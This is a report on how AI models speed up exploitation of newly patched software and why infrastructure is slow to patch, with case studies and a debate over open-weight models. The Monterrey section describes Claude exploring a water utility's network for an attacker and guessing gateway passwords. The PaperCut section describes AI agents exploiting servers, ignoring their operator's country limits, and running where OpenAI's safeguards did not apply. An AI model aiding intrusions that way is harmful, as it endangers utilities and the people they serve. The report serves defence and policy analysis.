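If a rumour is enough to help attackers find a flaw, developers have to hide that the flaw exists as well as how it works. That makes it hard to warn the people who will need the fix. A flaw in a common library may affect hundreds of manufacturers. Developers can tell them in advance so that they can release their own updates on the same day, but each manufacturer told might leak the information. Without that warning, the manufacturers would only start work on their updates when attackers start work on an attack.

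Shorter deadlines, such as Anthropic's new 30-day limit, don't protect a device that remains unpatched after the fix is out. Delaying publication of the technical details protects such a device less than it used to. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Anthropic withheld those reports from Mythos Preview in its June test, and the model still built eight exploits.

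### Shortening the patch gap

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. For Firefox, this would have removed most of the 19 days in Anthropic's study. They also advise against publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws.

But open-source projects rely on outsiders to review and test their code, so a project that prepares its security fixes in private gives up some of that help when a mistake would do the most harm. Privacy also protects users only until the fix is released. Anthropic's Windows results show that a model can work from the finished product, so the defence then depends on how fast people install the fix.

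Faster releases shorten the wait for a fix without hiding anything. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced that Mozilla would schedule an update every week instead of about every two weeks. Mozilla can still skip an update if nothing is ready or the quality is poor. TechSpot reports that Firefox also began moving to major releases every two weeks in September. *Google Doubles Chrome Update Velocity With New 2-Week Patch Schedule* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023 and switched to major releases every two weeks in September 2026. Google is now testing two security releases a week.

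If fixes become public at random times and go into the next release, the average wait is three and a half days with weekly releases and 42 hours with two evenly spaced releases a week. Both are much shorter than 19 days, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took only 12 hours, and Mozilla was already releasing weekly when Epoch attacked all six versions. Frequent releases make each exploit less valuable, because it may stop working within days and the attacker then has to build another, but many criminals could afford the $1,000 each one costs.

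A fix protects users only once it is running. Chrome downloads updates automatically but applies them only when the user restarts the browser, which people put off. Google says it takes one or two days to assess a flaw and write, test and release the fix, so the wait for a restart can be a large part of the remaining risk. On Apple computers, Chrome now restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to replace most parts of the browser while it runs. Organisations can already force their employees' browsers to restart after a set time.

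Forced updates are a good remedy for browsers and office computers, where a restart costs a few minutes. The main danger is a faulty update that reaches everyone at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. Makers usually guard against this by updating a small share of machines first and waiting for problems to appear, but waiting gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw that the fix reveals. Now that writing an exploit can take only hours, makers should have a specific reason for spreading a rollout over a week, at least for serious flaws that attackers can reach from the internet.

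Some customers will still want to wait. SecurityWeek reports that Google's version of Chrome for sensitive environments, where staff must vet changes, will continue to get major releases every eight weeks. Owners of pump controllers or hospital scanners may wait much longer for a patch, and they often can't let the devices restart on their own. Epoch's researchers were particularly worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive. At the speeds the researchers measured, an attacker could have a working exploit for most of that time.

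## Why does infrastructure take longer to patch?

A security fix can take most of a year to reach the machines that run a water plant or an electrical substation. The manufacturer has to build the fix into its own product, and the owner then has to wait to install it until the equipment can be shut down. Some devices never get a fix. But only a small share of flaws in operational technology need urgent patching, and many industrial devices are so easy to misuse that keeping attackers away from them matters more than patching them.

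### One fix on its way to a pump

Suppose the small water utility uses a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads the water level in a tank and switches the pump on and off. The controller's firmware contains wolfSSL, which received its fix on 9 April 2026. The utility doesn't know wolfSSL is there, because the manufacturer didn't provide a list of the firmware's components.

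The manufacturer therefore has to find the affected products and warn their owners, which can be slow. *Launched*, a summary by the industrial security company Dragos of its 2026 annual report, describes several investigations in which Dragos told manufacturers about flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for a public warning.

When a utility is warned about a vulnerable device, it has to work out whether it owns one. This takes hours with an up-to-date inventory of devices and firmware versions, according to *You Can't Patch a Running Plant*, a 2026 paper by three industrial security engineers, Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger. Without an inventory, somebody has to visit each site and look inside the cabinets.

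Once the new firmware is available, somebody has to test, ideally on a spare controller, that it still runs the utility's program and communicates with the other equipment. Operations, safety and maintenance staff all have to approve the change. The update then has to wait for a maintenance stop. Solsona Zea and colleagues write that these stops may be months apart or happen only once a year.

Installing the firmware may be quick, but before the pump goes back into service, staff have to confirm that the sensors read correctly, the alarms sound and the emergency stop works. They also need a copy of the old firmware and program in case the new version fails.

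If the manufacturer takes 90 days, testing and approval take a month, and the plant stops every March, the utility installs the April 2026 fix in March 2027, eleven months after wolfSSL published it. A plant that also stops in June, September and December could install it in September, after five months. An attacker with a good AI model may need only hours to turn a published fix into an exploit. Even in 2025, public exploits appeared a median of 24 days after disclosure, according to Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*.

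### Old equipment that can't stop

Some plants still supervise their machinery with servers running Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. Others have controllers with firmware from 2009. Solsona Zea and colleagues write that an owner depends on the manufacturer's firmware for 15 to 30 years. During that time, the owner can't read the source code, install security software on the controller, or replace a faulty component with another supplier's.

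If the manufacturer ends support or goes out of business, the owner is left with working hardware that nobody will patch. Replacing a controller can mean rewriting and retesting its program and rewiring the machine, so the job may cost far more than the device.

The equipment also has to keep running. A plant with two pumps can patch one while the other works, but a plant with only one has to fill its tanks first and finish patching before they run low.

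Safety rules add another delay. Some controllers exist only to prevent accidents, for example by shutting down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Independent bodies certify many of these controllers together with their firmware, so a manufacturer may need a new assessment before it can release a patch.

Even ordinary computers in a control room can be hard to update. Claroty, which sells security for industrial and medical equipment, says many makers of control systems require customers to run particular patch levels. An owner with a Windows fix ready to install may still have to wait for the turbine supplier to approve it.

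### A power company, a water utility and a hospital

A large electricity company has more staff and money for patching than most infrastructure owners. It may have a laboratory with copies of its controllers, and enough spare capacity to take equipment out of service one piece at a time. But it may also own thousands of devices in hundreds of substations, and a technician has to visit some of them.

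A power company also has to follow a mandatory standard, CIP-007-6. *CIP-007-6 R2 Security Patch Management* (Rosemond, 2026) describes the steps for companies overseen by the regional regulator Texas RE. At least every 35 days, a company has to review new security patches and decide which apply to its systems. Within another 35 days, it has to install each of those patches or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. A patch released just after one review can therefore wait 70 days before the company has to install it or make a plan. Even then, the standard sets no final date for installing the patch. The company chooses the plan's end date, and its own senior manager can approve an extension.

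CIP-007-6 covers only the parts of the grid whose failure would do the most damage. A separate standard for lower-impact sites, CIP-003-11, has no comparable patching schedule. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved this newer version in March 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). Neither standard covers most of the local lines that deliver power to homes.

A small water utility has far fewer devices and could perhaps patch them all in a few days, if it had someone to do it. One or two operators may run the plant and leave the controllers to the contractor who installed them. The main federal law on water security, passed in 2018, sets no patching deadline. It requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare emergency plans, but most American water systems are smaller. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70%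 of the systems it had recently inspected were violating the law and some had never changed default passwords.

Hospitals usually have larger IT departments, but their equipment is more varied. Scanners, infusion pumps and patient monitors come from many manufacturers, and the hospital has to wait for each manufacturer to test a patch on its own device. Staff can swap infusion pumps for updated ones a few at a time, but if the hospital has only one MRI scanner, patching it means rescheduling appointments.

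The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its guidance that it usually doesn't need to review a change made to a medical device only for security. Claroty's claim that hospitals need FDA approval before updating medical devices is therefore too strong. Since 2023, makers of new connected devices have had to show the FDA how they will supply patches, but scanners bought before then may stay in use for many years.

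### Who has to patch in three days?

The strictest American patching deadlines apply to these organisations only if the federal government owns them, as it does veterans' hospitals and some dams.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, set one of these deadlines in September 2026 for GitLab, a system programmers use to store and build software. On 10 September, GitLab's developers fixed a flaw that let anyone read files on a customer's server without logging in. Attackers began exploiting it a day later, according to *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026). On 11 September, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Federal agencies had three days to patch it, according to *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Hackers Exploit Maximum Severity Flaw in GitLabs* (Muncaster,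 2026) gives the deadline as 15 September, a day later than that, and notes that it was mandatory only for civilian federal agencies.

The rules behind such deadlines date from June. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the time allowed on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control?

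An agency has three days to fix the most dangerous combinations and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. It has up to 60 days to fix other flaws, or can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. In its announcement, CISA (2026) said that AI might further shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

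Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to fully implement the directive, according to Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements*, which advises them on including their industrial equipment. The directive exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. Contractors have to follow it only if their contracts require it. AFCEA, an association for defence and government technology, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure owners to follow it too. WaterISAC shared the news with water utilities, which don't have to comply, in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape*.

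CISA's previous directive set deadlines but carried no penalty for agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Organisations that scan their systems only periodically and rank flaws by severity score fall well short of what the new directive requires, according to the security company Tenable.

The three-day limit also assumes that a patch or other remedy already exists, as the law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. Bissett (2026), in *GitLab CVE-2026-85706*, lists six affected GitLab versions that got no fix because their support had ended. The newest had come out in May 2026 and lost support 91 days later. Customers on those versions could upgrade to a supported version, but the owner of an unsupported controller may have to buy a new one.

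### How many flaws need urgent action?

CISA published 508 advisories about industrial control systems in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). Dragos (2026) said in its February press release that 26% of advisories offered neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk, though the figure in its summary is 25%. According to the summary, Dragos staff had to come up with an alternative in 52% of cases. Official severity scores were wrong for a quarter of the flaws Dragos examined, so an owner who fixes flaws in order of score may start with the wrong ones.

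Dragos divides industrial flaws into three groups. In 2025 it classed 3% as "Now", which need immediate action, although the figure in the press release is 2%. Another 71% were "Next", which owners can handle with compensating controls or at the next maintenance stop. The remaining 27% were "Never", which are not worth fixing (the figures total 101% because of rounding). If 200 flaws affected a plant in a year and the same shares applied, about six would need urgent work.

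EmberOT found an even lower rate of known attacks. Of 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, only 29 had a confirmed real-world exploit.

That count is a minimum. Sivesind reports that fewer than 10% of industrial networks have monitoring, so many attacks would leave no record. These figures also come from before Mythos Preview, when exploits took more skill and time. Sivesind describes the "Now" group as flaws under active attack, so it should grow if AI makes exploits for industrial equipment easier to develop. Some of the 71% that could wait for a maintenance stop in 2025 may then need a compensating control immediately.

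### Commands that need no exploit

An attacker who can reach a controller often doesn't need a software flaw. Modbus, a communication protocol from 1979 that industrial equipment still uses, has no passwords in its standard form. A Modbus message can change a value in a device's memory, and if that value controls a valve, the valve moves. The message contains nothing that proves who sent it, so even a fully patched controller will carry out an attacker's command as if it came from an operator.

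DNP3, a protocol common in American substations, has optional authentication that many owners do not use. In 2025, politically motivated hackers targeted devices through both protocols, according to Dragos.

Other devices have passwords that anyone can look up. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. That type of controller came with the default password 1111, and federal agencies concluded that poor passwords and exposure to the internet had probably let the attackers in. Changing the password and disconnecting the controller from the internet would have protected it without new firmware.

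Estimates of how much industrial equipment outsiders can reach vary widely. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 134,000 exposed industrial control systems, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* reports nearly 20 million exposed devices, about 150 times as many, and a 332% increase in exposed devices and services. The larger count covers a much broader range of equipment, so it is a poor guide to how many pumps or turbines are at risk.

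Patrick Miller argues in the Ampyx Cyber article that owners of control systems have never been able to patch as fast as attackers work, and that they should put those systems behind a single, closely managed entry point. He notes that owners can change the answer to only one of CISA's four questions, which is whether outsiders can reach the system. Inside Privacy reports that taking a system off the internet can change its patching deadline under the federal rules.

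Miller is right about devices that accept any command or will never get a patch. The argument is weaker for equipment that must be reachable from the internet, such as the entry point.

### Keeping attackers away from the controller

Operators usually separate a plant from its office network with a firewall that blocks every connection except those on a short list. An attacker who breaks into the billing system then can't send commands to the pumps. The firewall protects every controller behind it, including unsupported ones, and helps against flaws nobody has found yet.

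After the WannaCry attack disrupted many British hospitals in 2017, the National Audit Office concluded that properly managed firewalls would have protected the health service's organisations whether or not they had installed Microsoft's patch.

However, Dragos found poor separation in 81% of its assessments. Solsona Zea and colleagues explain that many plants rely on the company's office network for logins, backups and remote access, each of which gives an attacker a possible way in. Contractors may also install their own connections. Staff have to find out which machines need to communicate before they can safely block traffic, and the engineers expect this kind of work to take most large organisations years.

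An attacker can also stop a plant without reaching its controllers. In many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025, attackers disabled the servers that operators used to monitor and control equipment, according to SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*. These servers often run conventional software, so owners can usually patch them sooner than controllers.

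Engineers and suppliers still need remote access. Solsona Zea and colleagues recommend routing all their connections through one well-protected computer that requires a second proof of identity, records what they do and ends each session after a set time. Stolen logins are the main weakness. In 73% of all incidents Dragos has handled, attackers had compromised credentials for this kind of intermediate computer or for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the company.

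In May 2025, attackers exploited two flaws in a mobile device management server at the edge of an American utility's network. They took user details and login tokens and used them to move through the network. The utility monitored neighbouring networks so little that investigators couldn't tell whether the attackers had moved towards its operational technology, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*.

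Owners therefore need to patch internet-facing firewalls and remote-access servers within days, even if the controllers behind them have to wait a year. A utility has far fewer of these machines than controllers, and it can often restart one without stopping a pump.

If a controller has to stay reachable, its owner can put a filter in front of it to inspect incoming traffic. For example, if an exploit works by sending the controller a name that is too long, the filter can discard any message containing such a name. Security companies call this virtual patching, and it gives the owner much of the benefit of the patch without changing the controller. It works only if somebody knows what the attack looks like and the filter can parse the industrial protocol. Even then, an attacker may find another way to trigger the same flaw.

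A stricter filter lets most computers read values from the controller but accepts commands only from a few approved machines. It can stop previously unseen attacks, but it fails if the attacker takes over one of the approved machines. Mistakes in the rules can also be dangerous, since blocking an operator's command could stop a pump or keep a valve open.

Monitoring helps when these barriers fail. Dragos reports that organisations with a full view of their industrial networks contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with an industry average of 42. Dragos sells monitoring, and organisations that buy it probably have better security in other ways, so monitoring may account for only part of the difference.

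### Running the plant by hand

In December 2015, Russian hackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The water authority at Aliquippa also switched to manual operation, and its customers did not lose water.

Manual operation works only if the equipment still has hand controls and local gauges and enough people know how to use them. A utility that needs one operator on a normal night may need someone at every pumping station during an attack. It might manage that for a weekend but probably not for a month. Staff can open a valve by hand, but they can't run a modern gas turbine that way, because its control system adjusts the fuel many times a second. Nurses can write records on paper and set many infusion pumps by hand, but a hospital with a disabled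 scanner has to send patients elsewhere for scans.

Operators also have to realise they are under attack. In 2025, 30% of the incidents Dragos handled began with staff noticing equipment behaving strangely. The company found that 82% of organisations had no clear rule for when such a problem should lead to a cyber investigation. If the attacker has changed what the screens show, staff may follow false readings until somebody checks a gauge.

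Manual operation keeps the service going while engineers rebuild the control system. To rebuild it, they need backups that an attacker can't alter and that include each controller's program and settings as well as the office files. Solsona Zea and colleagues warn that the original installation disks for some older systems may no longer exist. A utility can test its backups during a maintenance stop by restoring them to a spare controller and checking that it runs the pump.

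## What have attackers done with AI so far?

In 2026, attackers used AI agents to break into nearly 400 organisations in three days. Another attacker's model identified a water utility's industrial systems without being told to look for them. Attackers did not cut off power, water, healthcare or communications in any of the best-documented cases. Models have gone further in tests, where nobody was defending the equipment.

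### A simulated attack on industrial equipment

AISI's Cooling Tower simulation is one of the few public tests of whether a model can attack industrial equipment. The model has to get through ordinary office systems before it can attack the operational technology behind them. None of the models AISI tested up to February 2026 got past the third of the simulation's seven steps.

UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview also got stuck in the office systems in April. A newer version finished in about 3 of 10 attempts. It also took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as in April, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which covers AISI's 13 May update.

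At a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker who tried five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), if the attempts were independent and nobody reacted to the failures. Nobody could react in AISI's simulations, which had no defenders and, as The Decoder notes, no security tools. A well-run plant has both, and its operators may notice a pump behaving strangely. But most industrial networks have no monitoring, so the simulations may be more realistic for a small utility than they sound.

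### Monterrey: a password holds

By the time of AISI's tests, someone had already used AI against a real water utility. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos examined more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written scripts, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

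The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. On one server, Claude found an industrial gateway, a system that connects the plant's equipment to the office network and lets staff monitor and control the equipment.

The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems or real knowledge of them. Claude identified the gateway, classed it as a valuable target and found that only a password protected it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and passwords tailored to the victim, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no other sign that the attacker had reached the operational technology.

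Dragos found only well-known techniques and no sign of a zero-day. It concluded that AI models did not yet give attackers new ways to harm industrial equipment, but did make that equipment easier for someone already inside the office network to find. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the model had begun developing plausible ways in without any prior industrial context. The attacker used models that predate Mythos Preview, so Dragos' conclusion may not hold for newer ones.

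Dragos, which sells monitoring, also argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective. In this case prevention was only just enough. If the utility had kept a default password, as the Aliquippa water authority did in 2023, Claude's list would probably have included it.

### PaperCut: 395 organisations in three days

PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it published an advisory about flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using the fixes to develop exploits. GreyNoise, which studies attackers by drawing them to decoy systems, has published a timeline of what followed.

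At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker downloaded the advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch. AI agents compared the two versions, wrote exploits and tested them. In just under four hours they broke into a real server in Australia. The following morning the attacker launched hundreds of agents at once. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

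PaperCut's flaws were N-days by then, but the victims had only had four or five days to install the fix. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which can also run other companies' models, so the safeguards on OpenAI's own models did not apply. The DeepSeek models that AISI had tested were far behind Mythos Preview, so this attacker probably did not need a Mythos-class model to exploit newly patched flaws on a large scale. But the attacker had experience. GreyNoise had been watching attacks from the same server on other companies' equipment since early July.

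GreyNoise's breakdown by industry shows how far the attacker got. The last column counts cases where the attacker became a domain administrator, which gives control over an organisation's whole Windows network.

| Industry | Servers entered | Login details collected | Domain administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 204 | 129 | 7 |
| Manufacturing, industrial, energy and utilities | 13 | 7 | 0 |
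| Government | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Healthcare and social care | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| All other | 206 | 135 | 5 |
| Total | 440 | 280 | 12 |

Schools and universities probably suffered most because so many of them use PaperCut. The attacker also entered some infrastructure organisations, but GreyNoise did not see them lose control of their networks, and its report describes no interruption to their services. Stolen login details can still cause trouble later, especially at a utility that uses the same accounts for its office network and remote access to its plant.

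The number in the last column is low partly because the attacker chose to leave many victims alone for days after the first break-in. When the agents tried for full control and succeeded, they took between five minutes and about two and a half hours. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or pass the access to someone else.

The agents were also hard to control. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but 20 of the compromised servers, including nine in South Africa, were in countries on the list. An attacker who wants to spare hospitals or avoid provoking a particular government may not be able to rely on such instructions.

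Ordinary precautions helped. A Cloudflare filter stopped the attack on at least one target, and one of the three routes to full control worked only on networks that had not installed Microsoft fixes from 2021.

### PHP2Shell and "Black October"

So many critical flaws became public in October 2026 that some people called the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight incidents in about a week. The most serious was PHP2Shell, researchers' name for two flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites. Under the right conditions, either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

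PHP's developers had known of part of the problem for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing another problem found in an outside audit. Nobody could show how to exploit the flaw, and every proposed repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs or third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so work repeatedly stalled, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

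On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to take over a server using the same underlying mistake, which OpenAI reported independently that day. AI had turned a theoretical worry into a practical attack. Fixing the mistake became the foundation's top security priority, but it still took 71 days.

Information about the flaws leaked shortly before the fix was released. On 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. According to the foundation, Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, published it several hours before that. This gave attackers a chance to study the fix before other users received it. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026)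 reports that Chainguard did not respond to a request for comment.

But Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches and three days before the leak, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. The attacker either found the flaws independently or learned of them from one of the many people preparing the fix. The attempt shows that someone was using the flaws as zero-days, but not whether AI helped the attacker or whether anyone got in.

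Most evidence from the following days also concerns attempts. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports millions of them. In the much smaller sample described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), decoy servers received suspicious requests from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours, the earliest about 16 hours before the fix. The decoys could not be taken over, so they could not show whether an exploit worked. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the criminals had "limited success", and the SC Media UK headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* makes the same point.

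Owners caused much of the visible disruption themselves. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October as a precaution, Greig reports. Others spent the day finding out whether they used PHP and where to get the update, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The shutdowns inconvenienced the public, but taking a website offline does not stop physical equipment such as pumps.

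Many owners could not simply update, because the PHP project fixed only the four versions it still supports. The security company Mallory had counted about 884,000 internet-facing machines reporting an older version, or 59% of those that reported any version, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Some of these machines may have received a fix from another supplier.

### Spies, false leads and GitLab

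In the clearest known success with PHP2Shell, an attacker with suspected links to China took complete control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea on 25 October. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the findings of the Israeli security company Dream. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) puts the number of compromised firewalls at 24.

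The attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, and narrowed it to 240 in the chosen countries that ran a suitable version of PHP. The attack combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw known since May. On three servers in an environment linked to the US government, the attacker then stole login details and explored the internal network.

These were N-day attacks, which came four days after the PHP fix. But the firewalls contained PHP 8.0, a version the PHP project no longer repairs, so their owners had to wait for a fix from the firewall's manufacturer, just as the water utility had to wait for the manufacturer of its controller. The attackers got in through the firewalls, which is worrying because plants rely on firewalls to protect equipment that they cannot patch. Most owners could have prevented the attack by keeping the management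 page off the internet.

Dream's evidence that the attacker used AI is good but indirect. The attacker's machines had Claude Code installed, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. This evidence does not show which model did what, or whether the attacker could have managed without AI.

Palo Alto Networks withdrew part of another early report, which had said that an attacker used PHP2Shell to enter a European government agency and then used AI agents to steal passwords within two hours. The company retracted the link to PHP2Shell because it could not confirm how the attacker had got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The same article describes slow probing of 216 machines, including some at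 airports, banks and government bodies, though probing a machine does not mean controlling it. The security company CYFIRMA attributed the probing to a suspected North Korean group with moderate confidence.

Attackers also used a GitLab flaw of the highest severity against Alpine Linux, which maintains a version of Linux. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) says hackers exploited the flaw, while *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes only an attempt. Alpine rebuilt the server. It found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses, so an owner who doesn't also update Ruby can remain exposed.

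Cisco Talos describes a Chinese-speaking group that used AI to write exploit scripts, check its results and keep its access to web servers. The group got in through publicly disclosed flaws, and its victims included government and educational organisations.

### The physical damage so far

The most tangible damage of the autumn came from attacks with no established connection to AI. On 11 and 12 October, somebody changed the refrigeration settings at hundreds of supermarkets in France. By early November the attacks had spread to many other European countries, spoiling food and interrupting business, according to DomainTools. The attackers reportedly reached the systems' management pages and altered temperatures and defrosting cycles. As with controllers that accept any command, an attacker who can reach such a page and log in may not need an exploit.

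If AI lets more attackers find exposed equipment, as it did at Monterrey, this kind of attack could become more common without any advance in exploit writing. Although refrigerators are easier to disturb than power stations and a spoiled delivery is easier to replace than a city's water, the supermarket attacks show that somebody is willing to tamper with control systems in several countries, and that the systems' owners had left them exposed.

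### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert had objected to alarm about open models from the start. Interconnects' April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that Mythos posed a less hypothetical risk than earlier models had. On 6 October, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. Lambert expected that there would have been more incidents, but thought they would have been an acceleration of existing trouble.

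The main evidence was GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for more than a month. Lambert considered it as capable as Mythos Preview, yet little seemed to have changed. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) also notes that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then. In a test Blanco cites, GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, which supports Lambert's comparison for producing exploits.

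Lambert was responding to strong warnings. On 10 April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that if such capabilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had predicted chaos if attackers gained zero-days for nearly all the world's software. Lambert thought Mowshowitz's warning was the most reasonable.

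During Black October, in the 25 October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong. Five days later, Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted to being "nervous about it". Lambert was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for a costly change in how the whole industry works with software, and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far mostly affected companies with large digital products, but that this could change.

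Critics told Lambert that AI safety researchers had never said a true disaster would happen. Lambert replied that the public and the US government had understood them to say so anyway. Both can be right, because Wiblin did say a disaster would happen, while Anthropic said only that harm was possible.

Another reason GLM-5.3 is a weak test of what an open release in April would have done is that Glasswing's first members had been finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview for nearly five months when its weights came out. An April release would have given attackers the same ability before those repairs. Lambert's comparison leaves out the possibility that September and early October were quiet partly because defenders had used their lead, which would be evidence that the lead was useful. Six weeks was also a short time for attackers to adopt a large new model and for investigators to find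 out that they had.

The two sides also disagree about what governments should do about open models, and both have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei urges caution, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Supporters of open models argue that these models stop a few companies from controlling the technology. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more widespread. Uren interprets their statement to mean that they no longer believed anyone could keep the capability away from hostile users.

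### Which predictions can events test?

Lambert says that people who warn about open models have made "a falsifiable prediction" that current open models will cause harm on a new scale by crippling digital infrastructure. But none of the warnings Lambert quotes gives a date, an amount of harm or a way to tell whether an open model caused it. Lambert's own claim is also imprecise, because Lambert gives no number for either "fine" or an "acceleration".

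Anthropic's June forecast that comparable models would arrive within 6 to 12 months was much more precise, but if GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, they arrived sooner than that. The part of Mowshowitz's warning about zero-days can also be partly tested by counting the kinds of software in which models find serious flaws, but the part about chaos cannot be tested.

A useful prediction about infrastructure might be that by the end of June 2027, attackers using an open-weight model will cut off power or water to at least 10,000 people for a day. Confirming it would require evidence of which model the attackers used, and exploits rarely reveal that. Investigators could identify the AI tools at Monterrey, in the PaperCut campaign and in Dream's case because they had seen the attackers' own files or machines. Attackers who protect those better will leave fewer signs of AI, so the public list of AI-assisted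 attacks is probably incomplete and over-represents careless attackers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can wait and see what criminals do with open models, because their attacks are visible and people can respond as the damage mounts. It says waiting is dangerous only when an adversary hides until it is ready to strike, and gives a superintelligent AI as its example. The argument works well for ransomware gangs, who have to reveal themselves to demand money, but not for a state that breaks into a power grid and waits for a war, as Volt Typhoon appears to have done for years.

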